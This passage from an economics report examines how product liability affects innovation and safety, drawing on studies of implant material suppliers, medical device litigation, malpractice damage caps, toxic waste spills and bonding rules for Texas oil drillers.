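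profit = (*p* − *l*) × (1 − *p*)

The most profitable price is (1 + *l*)/2. At that price, the profit is (1 − *l*)²/4.

| Expected liability per unit (*l*) | Best price | Share of implant makers that buy | Supplier's profit from implants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 1.2 | None | 0% | 0 (supplier withdraws) |

While *l* is below 1, the supplier passes part of the liability on through a higher price, and some implant makers drop out. Once *l* reaches 1, the supplier would have to charge more than the material is worth to any implant maker, so it stops selling. In the model, innovation in implants then ends, even though nobody has sued an implant maker.

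The supplier loses little by leaving the implant market. If its other markets are 99 times as large, its total profit falls from 25 to 24.75, or by 1%, so it still has nearly the same reason to develop better materials. For real suppliers of polymers (the family of materials that includes plastics), implant sales were equivalent to only about 0.005% of their revenue from other industries.

This differs from the model in which higher liability encourages a company to replace a dangerous product with a safer one. DuPont paid the legal bills but could not redesign the jaw implant, because Vitek controlled the design. The practical way for DuPont to reduce its exposure to lawsuits was to stop selling.

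An implant maker's promise to pay its suppliers' legal costs is worth little if the maker goes bankrupt, as Vitek did, and negotiating separate contracts with many small implant makers could cost more than the sales were worth. Wealthy suppliers are also more attractive targets for lawsuits. Galasso and Luo expect similar withdrawals wherever large companies sell a general-purpose input to small, risky innovators, and they mention AI and robotics as possible examples.

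### How much innovation was lost?

Galasso and Luo measured the effect by comparing American patents for implants with those for other medical devices, using applications filed between 1985 and 1995. They identified implant patents by searching the text of each patent for words such as "implantable" and "prosthesis", and treated a patent category as an implant category if at least 80% of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, because the failures of those products could have discouraged inventors. The main sample had 46,645 patents in 2,696 categories.

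Their 2019 working paper contains enough information to work out the averages.

| Patents per category per year | 1985–1989 | 1990–1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants | 0.65 | 0.98 | +0.33 |
| Other medical devices | 1.17 | 2.06 | +0.89 |

If implant patents had also risen by 0.89, they would have reached 1.54 per category. The actual figure was 0.98, and this 36% shortfall is Galasso and Luo's main result. In the version they published in 2022, they still describe the effect on implants as large, and most of their additional tests give estimates close to the earlier ones.

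Implant patents rose by about half, so the 36% is a shortfall from expected growth rather than an absolute decline. Its size depends on assuming that both groups would have gained the same number of patents. Implant categories started from a much lower level, so it may be more reasonable to assume the same percentage growth. Implant patents would then have reached about 1.14, which makes the shortfall only 14%. A test of this kind in Galasso and Luo's appendix also gives about 14%, though that result is only marginally significant, and a second version gives about 27%. The direction of the effect is well supported, but 36% is toward the high end of what the patent data suggest.

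The movement of companies' researchers from implants to other devices can account for only a small part of the shortfall. When Galasso and Luo excluded everyone who patented in both areas, the estimate fell by only 17%. They also found a shortfall when they used drug patents as the comparison.

The most-cited fifth of patents, a rough indicator of the most valuable ones, also fell behind. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants were about 50% lower than expected, so the effect reached products close to sale, though that estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a 36% drop.

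### Was the shortage of materials the cause?

The jaw and breast implant scandals could also have reduced innovation by making patients afraid of all implants or making device makers worry more about being sued themselves. Galasso and Luo therefore compared American companies with foreign ones. Both faced American liability law when they sold in the United States, but foreign companies could more easily buy from suppliers outside the country.

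The shortfall in implant patents was about 0.45 per category per year for American companies and 0.11 for foreign companies. American companies had about two and a half times as many patents, which explains only part of the gap because their shortfall was more than four times as large. In British patent data, non-American applicants had no clear shortfall.

Other evidence suggests that materials mattered. The number of implant operations in hospitals did not fall relative to other procedures, so demand seems not to have fallen either. Implants that relied heavily on polymers fell further behind than other implants, although Galasso and Luo had trouble telling the two groups apart. The six companies with the most patents had the smallest proportional shortfall, perhaps because they could offer suppliers better guarantees.

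The shortfall began in 1990, two years before Dow left the market and three years before DuPont announced its withdrawal. Some suppliers may have tightened their terms earlier, and the shortfall grew about fourfold by 1995 as more of them left. But something besides the shortage probably contributed to the early shortfall.

As the model predicts, the suppliers' own innovation did not clearly change. Patents for the affected polymers kept pace with those for similar chemicals, and so did DuPont's. However, the estimate for the whole industry is too imprecise to rule out a fall of nearly a fifth.

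### The $4.1 billion estimate

Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing devices cost patients, hospitals and manufacturers at least $4.1 billion a year. For each type of device (hip implants, knee implants, pacemakers and cardiac catheters), they multiplied the number of missing devices by the number of procedures and by the estimated benefit of giving doctors one more device to choose from. For hips, that benefit was $8,165 per operation. With about 127,000 operations a year, one more hip device would be worth about $1 billion a year if every hospital considered using it.

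The total across the four types was $20.3 billion. Adjusting for the fact that most devices reach only some hospitals lowers it to $11.9 billion using typical figures for these products, or $4.1 billion using the lowest figure for any high-risk device.

Even the lowest estimate is doubtful. About 70% of it comes from cardiac catheters, which doctors usually remove at the end of the procedure. Suppliers had withdrawn from permanent implants, although DuPont also tightened its terms for temporary ones. The benefit per operation comes from data for 2009 to 2015, when an additional device may have been worth more or less than in the early 1990s. Galasso and Luo call the calculation illustrative.

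It also leaves out most of the harm that the missing devices might have caused. Some of those devices would have helped patients, while others might have failed as Vitek's implant did, after experts had judged its material safe. Galasso and Luo found that liability reduced the number of new implants, but they did not measure injuries avoided, so their study does not show whether patients were worse off overall.

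### Could liability have made DuPont a useful safeguard?

There is an argument for making suppliers liable when their customers cannot pay damages, as Vitek could not. A liable supplier could charge risky customers more or refuse to serve them. DuPont knew in 1967 that Teflon had failed in load-bearing joints, and it went on supplying Homsy and then Vitek for 22 years. If it had expected to pay for injuries, it might have stopped much sooner, and thousands of patients might have been spared.

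But DuPont was poorly placed to judge whether Homsy had solved the problem. It had no role in designing or testing the implant, and the FDA's advisers, whose job was to assess such evidence, accepted his claims. Suppliers responded to the lawsuits by cutting off whole classes of implants, including pacemakers and heart valves that patients needed to stay alive, rather than only the dangerous designs. Liability can discourage harmful products more selectively when it falls on a company that knows which ones are dangerous.

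### The 1998 act and the recovery

Congress tried to bring the suppliers back with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. Broader bills to reform product liability had failed in the Senate in 1992 and 1994, and President Bill Clinton had vetoed another in 1996. The new act leaves device makers liable and protects only companies that supply raw materials and components for implants. It protects these suppliers from liability if they take no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and if what they supply is not itself defective or dangerous.

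Courts already protected most such suppliers, as DuPont's victories showed. The act mainly helped by letting suppliers seek dismissal before they had spent years on their defense. In his *Statement on Signing the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998*, Clinton (1998) said that suppliers feared the cost of defending themselves even though no court had found them liable, but he overlooked the Oregon award. By 2016 suppliers had invoked the act in five cases and won all five.

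A year after the act, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in the supply of materials. In Galasso and Luo's data, the shortfall in American companies' implant patents began to shrink in 2000 and had disappeared by 2002. Implant patents did not then rise above their earlier level relative to other devices, as they might have if companies had only postponed their inventions. The inventions missing from the 1990s therefore seem to have been lost.

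The recovery is consistent with legal protection restoring innovation, but Galasso and Luo present this evidence as only illustrative. During the same years, device makers found new suppliers and substitute materials, and offered the remaining suppliers stronger guarantees and insurance. Any of these could have helped implant patents recover without the act. The statistical evidence for a difference between the years before and after the act is also weak.

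The act did not restore the open supply of earlier decades either. More than 20 years later, DuPont (2019) still told customers not to use its materials in implants without a written contract that acknowledged the use. DuPont now markets a line of healthcare materials, but its policy is to support customers that have shown they can deliver medical products responsibly. That may keep out another company like Vitek, but it could also make it harder for new companies without a track record to get started.

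## Medical devices and manufacturing: lawsuits and the direction of research

Unlike DuPont, a company that faces suits over its own product can try to develop a safer one. Liability may therefore change the direction of innovation (which kinds of new technology companies develop) as well as its rate (how much they produce). Economists have looked for both effects among medical device makers and, with weaker data, across American manufacturing.

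### Mass lawsuits against device makers

In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. They divided each company's business into the FDA's narrow product categories, such as pulmonary valves. For each year and each of 2,089 categories, they recorded whether a company had applied to the FDA to sell a new device.

They then matched the applications to multidistrict litigation, a procedure that sends similar federal suits from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial. In 2018, 97% of new federal product suits against device makers went through this procedure. The study covers 37 of these litigations, with about 215,000 suits against 16 of the companies over 28 device categories.

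In a year without active litigation, a company had a 37% chance of filing at least one application in a category that drew suits. During litigation, the chance fell to 21.5%, a drop of about 40%. The median litigation lasted about seven years. Over that time, a company would be expected to file applications in 1.5 of the years on average, compared with 2.6 without litigation.

Active litigation is rare in the data, so the range of uncertainty is wide, and the true fall could be between about 18% and 66%. When Galasso and Luo compared the devices under suit only with the same company's most similar devices, the estimated fall was smaller, at about 26%.

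Counting applications also overstates innovation. For about 99% of the new-device applications the FDA received in these years, the company only had to show that its device was substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The study therefore mostly measures how often companies update familiar products, and it provides little evidence about new kinds of device.

The defendants' slowdown did not extend to closely related categories, and they filed more applications for other devices in the same medical specialty, which suggests that they moved staff and money there. Rivals selling the same kind of device as the defendant also slowed down, by about 6 percentage points. Earlier research found that rivals introduce more products after a company recalls a device, because they face less competition, but mass litigation seems to worry rivals more than it helps them.

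### Why companies waited

The gap in new products lasted as long as the litigation did, whether that was three years or ten, and applications returned to normal about two years after it ended. Defendants were apparently waiting for the courts rather than taking the time needed to develop a safer device.

Companies have a legal reason to delay redesigning a device while patients are suing over it, because the patients' lawyers may argue that the redesign proves the original was defective. States differ on whether a jury can hear this argument, but lawyers advise companies to be careful, and people in the industry told Galasso and Luo that they worried about it. A company may also wait to learn from the litigation what safety standard courts and regulators will expect.

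Research continued during litigation. Patents in the affected fields did not fall and may have risen, although the FDA's product categories only roughly match patent categories. The slowdown was similar whether the company eventually won, lost or settled, so large damages awards don't explain it.

This is much less alarming than the loss of implant patents after the suppliers withdrew. But delay harms patients if the company is holding back a safer replacement. Galasso and Luo suggest a fixed time limit for mass litigation, which would shorten the delay without reducing what companies owe.

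The study also covers only large companies. Most of them sell many kinds of device and can survive years of litigation over one. A start-up with a single product might not, and its failure would not appear in these data.

### Injury reports that lawyers could not see

Comparing years with and without litigation could be misleading if something else affects both lawsuits and new products. For example, bad publicity about a device might attract lawyers and discourage doctors from using it. Galasso and Luo therefore looked for changes in litigation that were unrelated to a company's plans for new products.

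One came from an administrative shortcut at the FDA. Manufacturers must report injuries and malfunctions to the agency, which publishes the reports in a database that lawyers search for possible cases. In the 1990s, only about 15 people were reviewing thousands of reports a month, so the FDA let makers of certain devices send quarterly summaries instead. Between 1999 and 2019 it received 5.8 million reports in this form and published none of them. It said the format did not fit the public database. A former head of the FDA had never heard of the program, which ended in 2019, a few months after Kaiser Health News revealed it.

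Suppose two companies sell similar, equally troublesome devices, and each reports 1,000 problems. The first files every report publicly, while the second files 200 publicly and puts the other 800 in summaries. A lawyer searching the database will find 1,000 reports about the first company and 200 about the second. If the first company faces more suits and then introduces fewer products, the suits are a more likely cause than problems with the device.

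Public reports predicted lawsuits, but hidden reports did not. Galasso and Luo again found that litigation reduced applications when they used only the variation in litigation that came from reports being hidden. They got the same result when they instead used whether a company was likely to know about the program, which doesn't depend on what the company chose to report.

These estimates are impossibly large. They imply that litigation lowers the yearly chance of an application by 353 and 109 percentage points, but a probability cannot fall by more than 100. Galasso and Luo take this as a sign that their main estimate may be too low. A more likely explanation is that public reports also reduce innovation in other ways, such as by making doctors reluctant to buy the device, and the method attributes the whole effect to lawsuits. The test supports the direction of the main result but not its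 size.

### *Riegel v. Medtronic*

The second source of variation was the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). The riskiest devices, such as pacemakers, need premarket approval from the FDA, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. The Court held that this approval blocks state-law suits over the features the FDA has reviewed, usually the design. People can still sue over devices the FDA cleared because they were equivalent to an existing product.

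Defenders of this kind of preemption argue that a jury sees only the patient a device harmed, while the FDA also considers the many it helped. Lawyers tried to get around the ruling, for example by claiming a device had been badly made rather than badly designed. But the yearly chance of litigation over devices with premarket approval still fell by about 3 percentage points relative to cleared devices that had drawn many injury reports.

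Before 2008, litigation over an approved device reduced the chance of a new application by 12 percentage points, but after 2008 it had no measurable effect. The suits that survived after 2008 were less often about design, so the change fits the explanation that companies delay because they fear a redesign will count against them.

Galasso and Luo also used the ruling to re-estimate the effect of litigation, and again got an impossibly large result, a fall of 141 percentage points. This is probably because *Riegel* helped every company with an approved device, including those that no one had sued. The ruling removed the threat of lawsuits as well as actual lawsuits, but the method attributes the whole effect to actual lawsuits.

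Their figures still show how innovation changed when the Court removed most design liability. Multiplying the 3-point fall in litigation by the 141-point effect implies that the yearly chance of a new application for an approved device rose by about 4 percentage points relative to the comparison devices. This is some of the most direct evidence that a liability shield increases the number of new products. The estimate would be wrong if some other change around 2008 affected the two groups differently. Galasso and Luo's tests of safety do not compare the years before and after the ruling, so they do not show whether the additional devices were as safe.

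### Were the later devices safer?

Galasso and Luo first tested safety by counting the injury and malfunction reports later filed about each new device. Devices that a company introduced during the litigation drew about 60% fewer reports of any kind and 75% fewer reports of injury or death than those it had introduced in the same category before the litigation. The share of reports that involved injury or death also fell by 21 percentage points.

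These numbers could fall without any improvement in safety. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device, and a device with half the sales will produce about half the reports. They used the share of serious reports partly to get around this problem, but that share depends on how people report minor faults. If an old device had 40 serious reports out of 100 and its replacement has 40 out of 160, the share drops from 40% to 25% even though as many patients were hurt. Galasso and Luo also point out that doctors may have stopped using devices of the litigated kind on their sickest patients, who are most likely to die or suffer complications.

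Lawsuits may also distort the reports, as they did for vaccines. A manufacturer that learns of an injury through a lawsuit may have to report it to the FDA, which makes the old device look worse than it was and its replacement look better by comparison.

The estimates for devices introduced after the litigation ended are another reason for caution. They imply about 98% fewer reports of injury or death, which is more than safer design alone is likely to explain.

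The second test uses patents instead of injury reports. Galasso and Luo searched the titles and abstracts of about 114,000 device patents for words such as "safe", "reliable", "error" and "failure", and classified 6.6% of the patents as related to safety. During litigation, safety patents rose by 1.7 percentage points as a share of a company's patents in the affected fields. The chance that the company filed at least one safety patent rose by about 3 percentage points, though this increase was only marginally significant. Both measures returned to normal when the litigation ended.

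This is better evidence that the direction of research changed, because it doesn't depend on sales or reporting habits. But it measures what companies were trying to invent, and a patent that mentions safety may never lead to a safer product. Together, the two tests make it likely that litigation pushed research toward safety, but they don't show how many injuries this prevented.

### Liability costs and research spending in the 1980s

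Companies also respond to the threat of lawsuits before anyone sues. The threat can have a different effect from an actual suit, because a company that has not yet sold a product can make it safer without creating evidence a plaintiff could use.

Viscusi and Moore (1993) compared liability insurance costs with research spending among large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At the average level of liability costs in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to a firm's size by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as we would expect if companies were redesigning products to avoid suits over defective designs. Where liability costs were very high relative to sales, liability instead led firms to do less research and introduce fewer new products.

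This pattern makes sense because a moderate threat of liability gives a company a reason to improve its product, while a very large one can make the product line not worth keeping. The pattern also fits the withdrawal of Bendectin and of DuPont's implant materials.

The study compares different firms at about the same time, so it cannot easily separate cause from effect. A maker of medical equipment usually does more research than a maker of paper and also attracts more injury suits. Comparing the two would suggest that liability encourages research even if it had no effect. Viscusi (2012), in *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, reports that industries with many patents or rapid technological change had higher liability costs relative to sales. He interprets this as a sign that courts dislike new technology, but it also means that innovation may have caused the liability. He accepts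 that "sorting out causality remains difficult".

The finding that research falls at high liability costs has a similar weakness. Liability costs are measured as a share of sales, so the measure rises when sales collapse, as with the aircraft makers' cost per new plane. A declining firm may cut research because it has little income, and the data would then show high liability costs alongside low research even if liability didn't cause the cut.

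Viscusi draws a more negative conclusion from this work than other economists do. In the Brookings article *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, Galasso and Luo treat the average result as evidence against a general chilling effect. Viscusi emphasizes the reversal and doubts that consumers would have paid for all the extra safety that moderate liability produced. He also cites a study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who found that state laws limiting liability were associated with about 24,000 fewer accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. That figure covers nearly all accidents not involving motor vehicles, including many in which no product was at fault, so it is weak evidence of how manufacturers responded.

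### When doctors are liable

*Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2017) has better data for separating cause from effect, because it follows the same states before and after a change in the law. It studies limits on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what doctors can expect to pay for malpractice. Twenty-five states introduced or removed such limits between 1985 and 2005.

Inventors in a state applied for about 14% fewer medical device patents while one of these limits was in force. A typical state that would otherwise have produced 28 a year produced about four fewer. Most of the fall came after five years. If liability holds back new devices, the limits should have increased innovation.

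Galasso and Luo's explanation is that a doctor who fears being sued will pay for technology that makes a bad outcome less likely, such as a better monitor, a thin guidewire that can be steered through narrow arteries, or a tool that makes a difficult cesarean delivery easier. Insurance usually pays the damages, but a claim still takes up the doctor's time, causes stress and damages their reputation. In their working paper, Galasso and Luo (2016) cite an estimate that the average doctor spends more than four years of a 40-year career with an open malpractice claim.

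In their model, a technology's value is its benefit to the patient minus the probability of a bad outcome times what that outcome costs the doctor. The table applies the model to invented numbers.

| Technology | Benefit to patient | Risk of a bad outcome | Value if a bad outcome costs the doctor 0.5 | Value if it costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing device | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Safer device, slightly less effective | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
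| Riskier device, more effective | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.175 | 0.515 |

The doctor replaces the existing device with the safer one and rejects the riskier one when liability is high, and does the opposite when it is low. A limit on damages therefore reduces the reward for inventing safer devices and raises it for more effective but riskier ones. Whether total innovation rises or falls depends on which kind inventors have more ideas for. In the model, innovation falls if the existing technology is risky enough, because much of the demand for new devices then comes from doctors who want to avoid suits.

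The results broadly match this explanation. Patents fell substantially in surgery and orthopedics, where patients often sue, while the declines in dentistry and optics were small and statistically insignificant. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general decline in inventing doesn't explain the result.

Another possible explanation is that the limits also reduced what device makers might have to pay, since most applied to all injury suits. Galasso and Luo reject this in the working paper, partly on the ground that federal law already blocked state suits against device makers. That argument is weaker, because *Riegel* later confirmed this protection only for the small group of devices with premarket approval. A better reason is that one state's limit would have little effect on a manufacturer selling nationwide.

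That argument alone doesn't explain why the fall was mostly among inventors in the states that passed the limits, because a national manufacturer would hardly notice the change in one state's demand either. Part of the explanation is that many device inventors are practicing doctors, who design tools for problems they face in their own work. The result may therefore not apply to industries whose users don't invent.

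The number of lost patents also overstates the loss to patients. The limits had no clear effect on the most-cited fifth of patents, which are probably the most valuable, or on the least-cited fifth. Some of the missing devices would mainly have protected doctors from lawsuits and done little for patients. Because malpractice is a form of negligence, the study shows that liability can encourage safer technology without being strict.

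### Publicity without liability for the manufacturer

Lawsuits bring publicity, and publicity alone might be enough to make companies work on safety. Galasso and Luo examined this possibility by studying an accident with CT scanners, which use X-rays to produce detailed images of the body. The accident drew publicity, but the manufacturers were not held liable.

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. It had made the error when it changed the scanner's settings the year before. The New York Times published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over the next two years. The FDA investigated for a year and concluded that the two manufacturers, GE Healthcare and Toshiba, had not broken its rules. The courts also cleared them of liability.

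Scanner makers shifted their work toward radiation safety. Brookings reports that from 2005–2009 to 2010–2015, patents related to radiation safety rose by more than 100% relative to other patents for radiation diagnostic equipment. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) also found that the companies introduced more new products.

Some of this work fixed the immediate problem by adding displays of the dose and alarms for when it was too high. The companies also revived an old method of constructing images that could reduce radiation by up to 80% or 90% in some uses. They had neglected it for years because it was slow and produced images that looked unfamiliar to radiologists. After the accidents, hospitals were willing to accept these drawbacks for a lower dose. Companies that had no part in the accidents also responded, and the largest ones did so fastest.

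The case shows that a manufacturer doesn't have to lose in court before it invests in safety. But it doesn't fully separate the effect of publicity from that of liability. In 2009 the companies could not have known they would win, and hospitals could still be sued for malpractice, which would have made safer scanners more attractive to them. The FDA was also recommending changes. Publicity works best when the danger is easy to understand and buyers can choose a safer product, as hospitals could here. It would do less for people harmed by a product they did not choose.

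### The rate and the direction of innovation

Much of the apparent disagreement in the evidence on the rate of innovation comes from studies measuring different things. Lawsuits already under way delay new products, while the prospect of being sued can encourage research into making products safer. Patents can therefore hold steady while FDA applications fall. *Riegel* fits this explanation less well, because removing most design liability seems to have increased applications even though it also removed a reason to invest in safety. This may be because the companies affected already had to meet the FDA's strictest standard.

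The size of liability costs also matters. In the studies where liability is associated with more research, companies could afford these costs and could reduce them by changing a product. Liability has harmed innovation most where companies lacked one of these advantages, as with the suppliers of implant materials.

The evidence on the direction of research is more consistent. Device makers filed more safety patents while being sued, and scanner makers filed more after bad publicity. When states limited doctors' liability, device patents fell most in the fields where patients sue most often. Each study has flaws, but they rely on different data and events, so the same error is unlikely to explain all their results.

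Shifting research toward safety does not always produce better technology. In an experiment Viscusi published in 1999, judges preferred older products with well-known hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average. If companies expect judges to think this way, they may improve familiar products and avoid unfamiliar ones that would prevent more harm. None of these studies measures that loss, and Galasso and Luo name it as a subject for future research.

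## Toxic waste, oil drilling and nuclear power

When a factory leaks chlorine or an oil well contaminates groundwater, many of the victims are neighbors who never bought anything from the company. Shavell's theory therefore makes a stronger case for strict liability here than for vaccines or implants. Hazardous industry also provides a rare example of the law changing from negligence to strict liability, which 14 American states adopted for toxic waste cleanup between 1988 and 1995. Economists have studied how this and related changes affected spills, pollution and the kinds of company that do dangerous work, but these studies do not measure the effect on invention.

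### When a firm owes more than it owns

Even under strict liability, a firm can pay no more than it is worth. Suppose a firm worth $1 million has a 1-in-100 chance each year of causing a $50 million loss. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the firm's expected payment is only $10,000. The firm is almost entirely judgment-proof, so liability gives it little reason to reduce the risk.

Suppose a precaution costs 0.10 and halves the chance of an accident. It reduces expected harm by 0.25, so it is worth taking. The table shows what firms of different sizes would expect to pay, assuming a court can tell whether they took the precaution and would treat skipping it as negligent.

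| Firm's wealth | Strict liability: cost with and without the precaution | Negligence: cost with and without the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 and 0.01 (skips it) | 0.10 and 0.01 (skips it) |
| 15 | 0.175 and 0.15 (skips it) | 0.10 and 0.15 (takes it) |
| 50 | 0.35 and 0.50 (takes it) | 0.10 and 0.50 (takes it) |

The firm worth 15 is more careful under negligence because the precaution then frees it from all liability, which saves it 0.15. Under strict liability the precaution only halves its expected payment, which saves it 0.075, less than the precaution costs. *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management* (Alberini and Austin, 1998) uses a model that Shavell published in 1984 to derive the same prediction, that small firms may take more care under negligence and large firms under strict liability. Later models are less clear-cut, and in one of them a firm close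 to bankruptcy may take too much care because the money it spends on safety is money it would have lost in an accident anyway.

Compulsory insurance is one remedy. If the firm worth 1 must insure against the full loss, a fair premium is 0.50 without the precaution and 0.25 with it. The firm will then take the precaution, because it costs 0.10 and lowers the premium by 0.25. Compulsory insurance will also lead a firm to stop the dangerous work if it earns only 0.30 a year from it, before paying for safety or insurance. Society is better off as a result, because even with the precaution the work costs 0.35 a year in safety spending and expected harm.

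*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on frontier AI, points out that the law has to require this insurance, because a judgment-proof firm gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never pay. The insurer must also be able to check whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium to firms that take the precaution and firms that don't, and a firm saves 0.10 by skipping it.

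### Strict liability for toxic waste

The federal Superfund law of 1980 makes companies strictly liable for cleaning up the country's worst toxic waste sites. States passed their own laws for less serious sites, and some of these required the state to prove negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995.

Alberini and Austin used these differences to test whether strict liability reduces chemical spills at factories and other fixed sites. They counted spills of acids, ammonia, chlorine and solvents in a federal database for 1987 to 1995. States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than negligence states with similar amounts of industry. For solvents, the gap disappeared once they accounted for the types of factories in each state.

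Strict liability may not have caused the extra spills, because a state with many spills has more reason to adopt a tough law. Alberini and Austin examined this possibility in a second paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (1999), using the number of people injured in spills. In a simple comparison, strict liability again looked harmful, with more than twice as many injuries as in comparable negligence states. Injuries were still about 40% higher under strict liability after they allowed for permanent differences between states.

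Alberini and Austin then used past spills and injuries, along with other state characteristics such as education and voting, to predict the probability that a state would have strict liability. States with more past spills and injuries were much more likely to have it. When the researchers replaced the actual law with the predicted probability in their analysis, the result reversed, and strict liability was associated with about half as many injuries. In a separate analysis of states that already had strict liability, injuries fell by about 10% over five years. In the version they published in 2002, they conclude that strict liability made spills rarer and less severe.

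The result should be treated with caution because its direction depends on the method used. The two-step method works only if the characteristics that predict a state's law affect injuries solely through that law. Past spills don't meet this condition, because they also reflect how dangerous a state's factories are. A state that adopts strict liability after a few unusually bad years would probably have fewer injuries afterwards under any law. Alberini and Austin also could not calculate the margins of error their method requires, so the estimate may be less certain than it looks. They make a good case against the simple comparison, but they do not firmly establish that strict liability halved injuries.

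The state laws were also a fairly weak form of strict liability. They mainly covered cleanup costs, and companies already faced strict liability for the worst sites under federal law. In 1995 only 15 states required polluters to compensate the people affected, and usually only for drinking water or temporary relocation. In states with strict liability, requirements to compensate victims and punitive damages for uncooperative companies were each associated with roughly a fifth to a quarter fewer acid spills. This suggests that the amount a company could owe matters, as well as whether liability is strict.

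### Did dangerous work move to smaller firms?

The second paper also found that in states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of large plants had no clear link to injuries. In negligence states, a 1% increase in the number of large plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. Alberini and Austin suggest that large companies responded to strict liability by shifting risky work to small firms that could not pay for an accident.

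In one well-known example, Allied Chemical stopped making the pesticide Kepone itself in 1973 and gave the work to Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Kepone dust covered the floor of the plant, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. Both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River in Virginia. The federal government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

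Alberini and Austin summarize a 1990 study of workers' exposure to toxic substances, in which Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found signs of a wider pattern. From the 1970s, employers became liable for diseases that appear long after a worker's exposure. Especially large numbers of small firms then entered the manufacturing industries where this liability was highest. A small firm has little to lose and may have closed by the time its workers fall ill. But the pattern does not show that large companies set up these firms or sent them the work, and small firms might have been growing in those industries for other reasons.

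The data on spills give less support for such a shift. Small plants made up about the same share of all plants in strict liability states as in negligence states, and their share rose only from 67% in 1987 to 70% in 1995. Alberini and Austin (2002), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, conclude that small firms may have specialized in riskier processes without becoming more numerous. They may also simply have been less careful than large firms, as the judgment-proof example predicts.

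Alberini and Austin also had no data on companies' wealth, so they counted a plant as small if it had fewer than 20 employees, even though a plant of that size could belong to a very rich company. Their results fit the idea that strict liability works better on firms that can pay, but showing that dangerous work moved from one company to another would require data on individual companies.

### Compulsory bonds for Texas drillers

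Oil drilling provides better evidence on firms that cannot pay. When a well stops producing, its operator is supposed to seal it so it doesn't leak methane or contaminate groundwater, but an operator that goes bankrupt can leave this job to the state. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) puts the typical cost of sealing a well at $20,000 to $180,000. In Texas around 2000, the smallest fifth of operators each took in less than about $27,000 a year, so sealing one well could cost some of them several years' revenue.

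In 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every drilling operator to post a bond or similar security. With a bond, an outside company guarantees to pay for environmental damage if the operator does not. That company charges more to operators with few assets or a poor safety record, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The law made drillers' existing liability harder to escape through bankruptcy but did not add any new liability.

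Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the results. The table combines several estimates from the study's appendix.

| Outcome | Change around the new requirement |
|---|---|
| Share of the smallest fifth of operators leaving the industry in a year | Rose from 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Share of the largest fifth leaving in a year | Almost unchanged, at about 7% |
| Oil and gas output of the smallest four-fifths of operators | About 5% lower |
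| Unsealed wells that departing operators abandoned, per lease | 65% lower |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | 25% lower |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active drilling rig | 51% to 69% lower |

The output result has a particularly good comparison group. Texas assigns each operator a month to renew its yearly license, and operators had to post the bond at their first renewal from March 2002 onward. Boomhower could therefore compare operators with and without bonds in the same month, when they faced the same oil price. In the years before and after, license renewals changed output by only about 1%.

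The environmental results rely more on comparing Texas before and after the law. Boomhower also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change, and again found large falls in abandoned wells and blowouts. The blowout estimate is less certain because he could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators. He also dates the improvements in blowouts and violations from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to post a bond. Operators may have been improving their records early to get a better price on their bonds, but the improvements could also have had other causes.

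Part of the improvement came because the small operators with the worst records left and larger operators with better records took over most of their production. Some high-cost drilling ended altogether, but Boomhower thinks that drilling may have done more harm than good. The yearly exit rate for all operators fell from 14.9% in 2002 to 5.5% in 2003, lower than before the law, which suggests that some operators merely left sooner than they would have otherwise.

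Bonds work only if they are large enough. Ho's *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds were too small to cover the average cost of sealing an abandoned well in 11 of 13 states. An operator can also avoid the cost of sealing an old well by transferring it to another company first. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman's *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* tracked wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8% changed hands in a typical year, and the least valuable ones usually went to smaller companies.

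Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been sealed than similar wells that had not been sold. Some of these sales make economic sense because a small company with low costs can keep an old well running for longer, but that does not explain why wells that produce nothing stay unsealed. A bond covering the full cost of sealing would make selling a well a much less useful way to avoid that cost.

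### Parent companies and their subsidiaries

A large company can also limit its liability by putting dangerous work in a subsidiary, a separate company that it owns. If the subsidiary cannot pay for a cleanup, the parent usually loses only what it invested. Some federal appeals courts had made it fairly easy to hold parents liable under Superfund, while others had not. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable only if it ran the polluting plant itself or abused the legal separation between the two companies.

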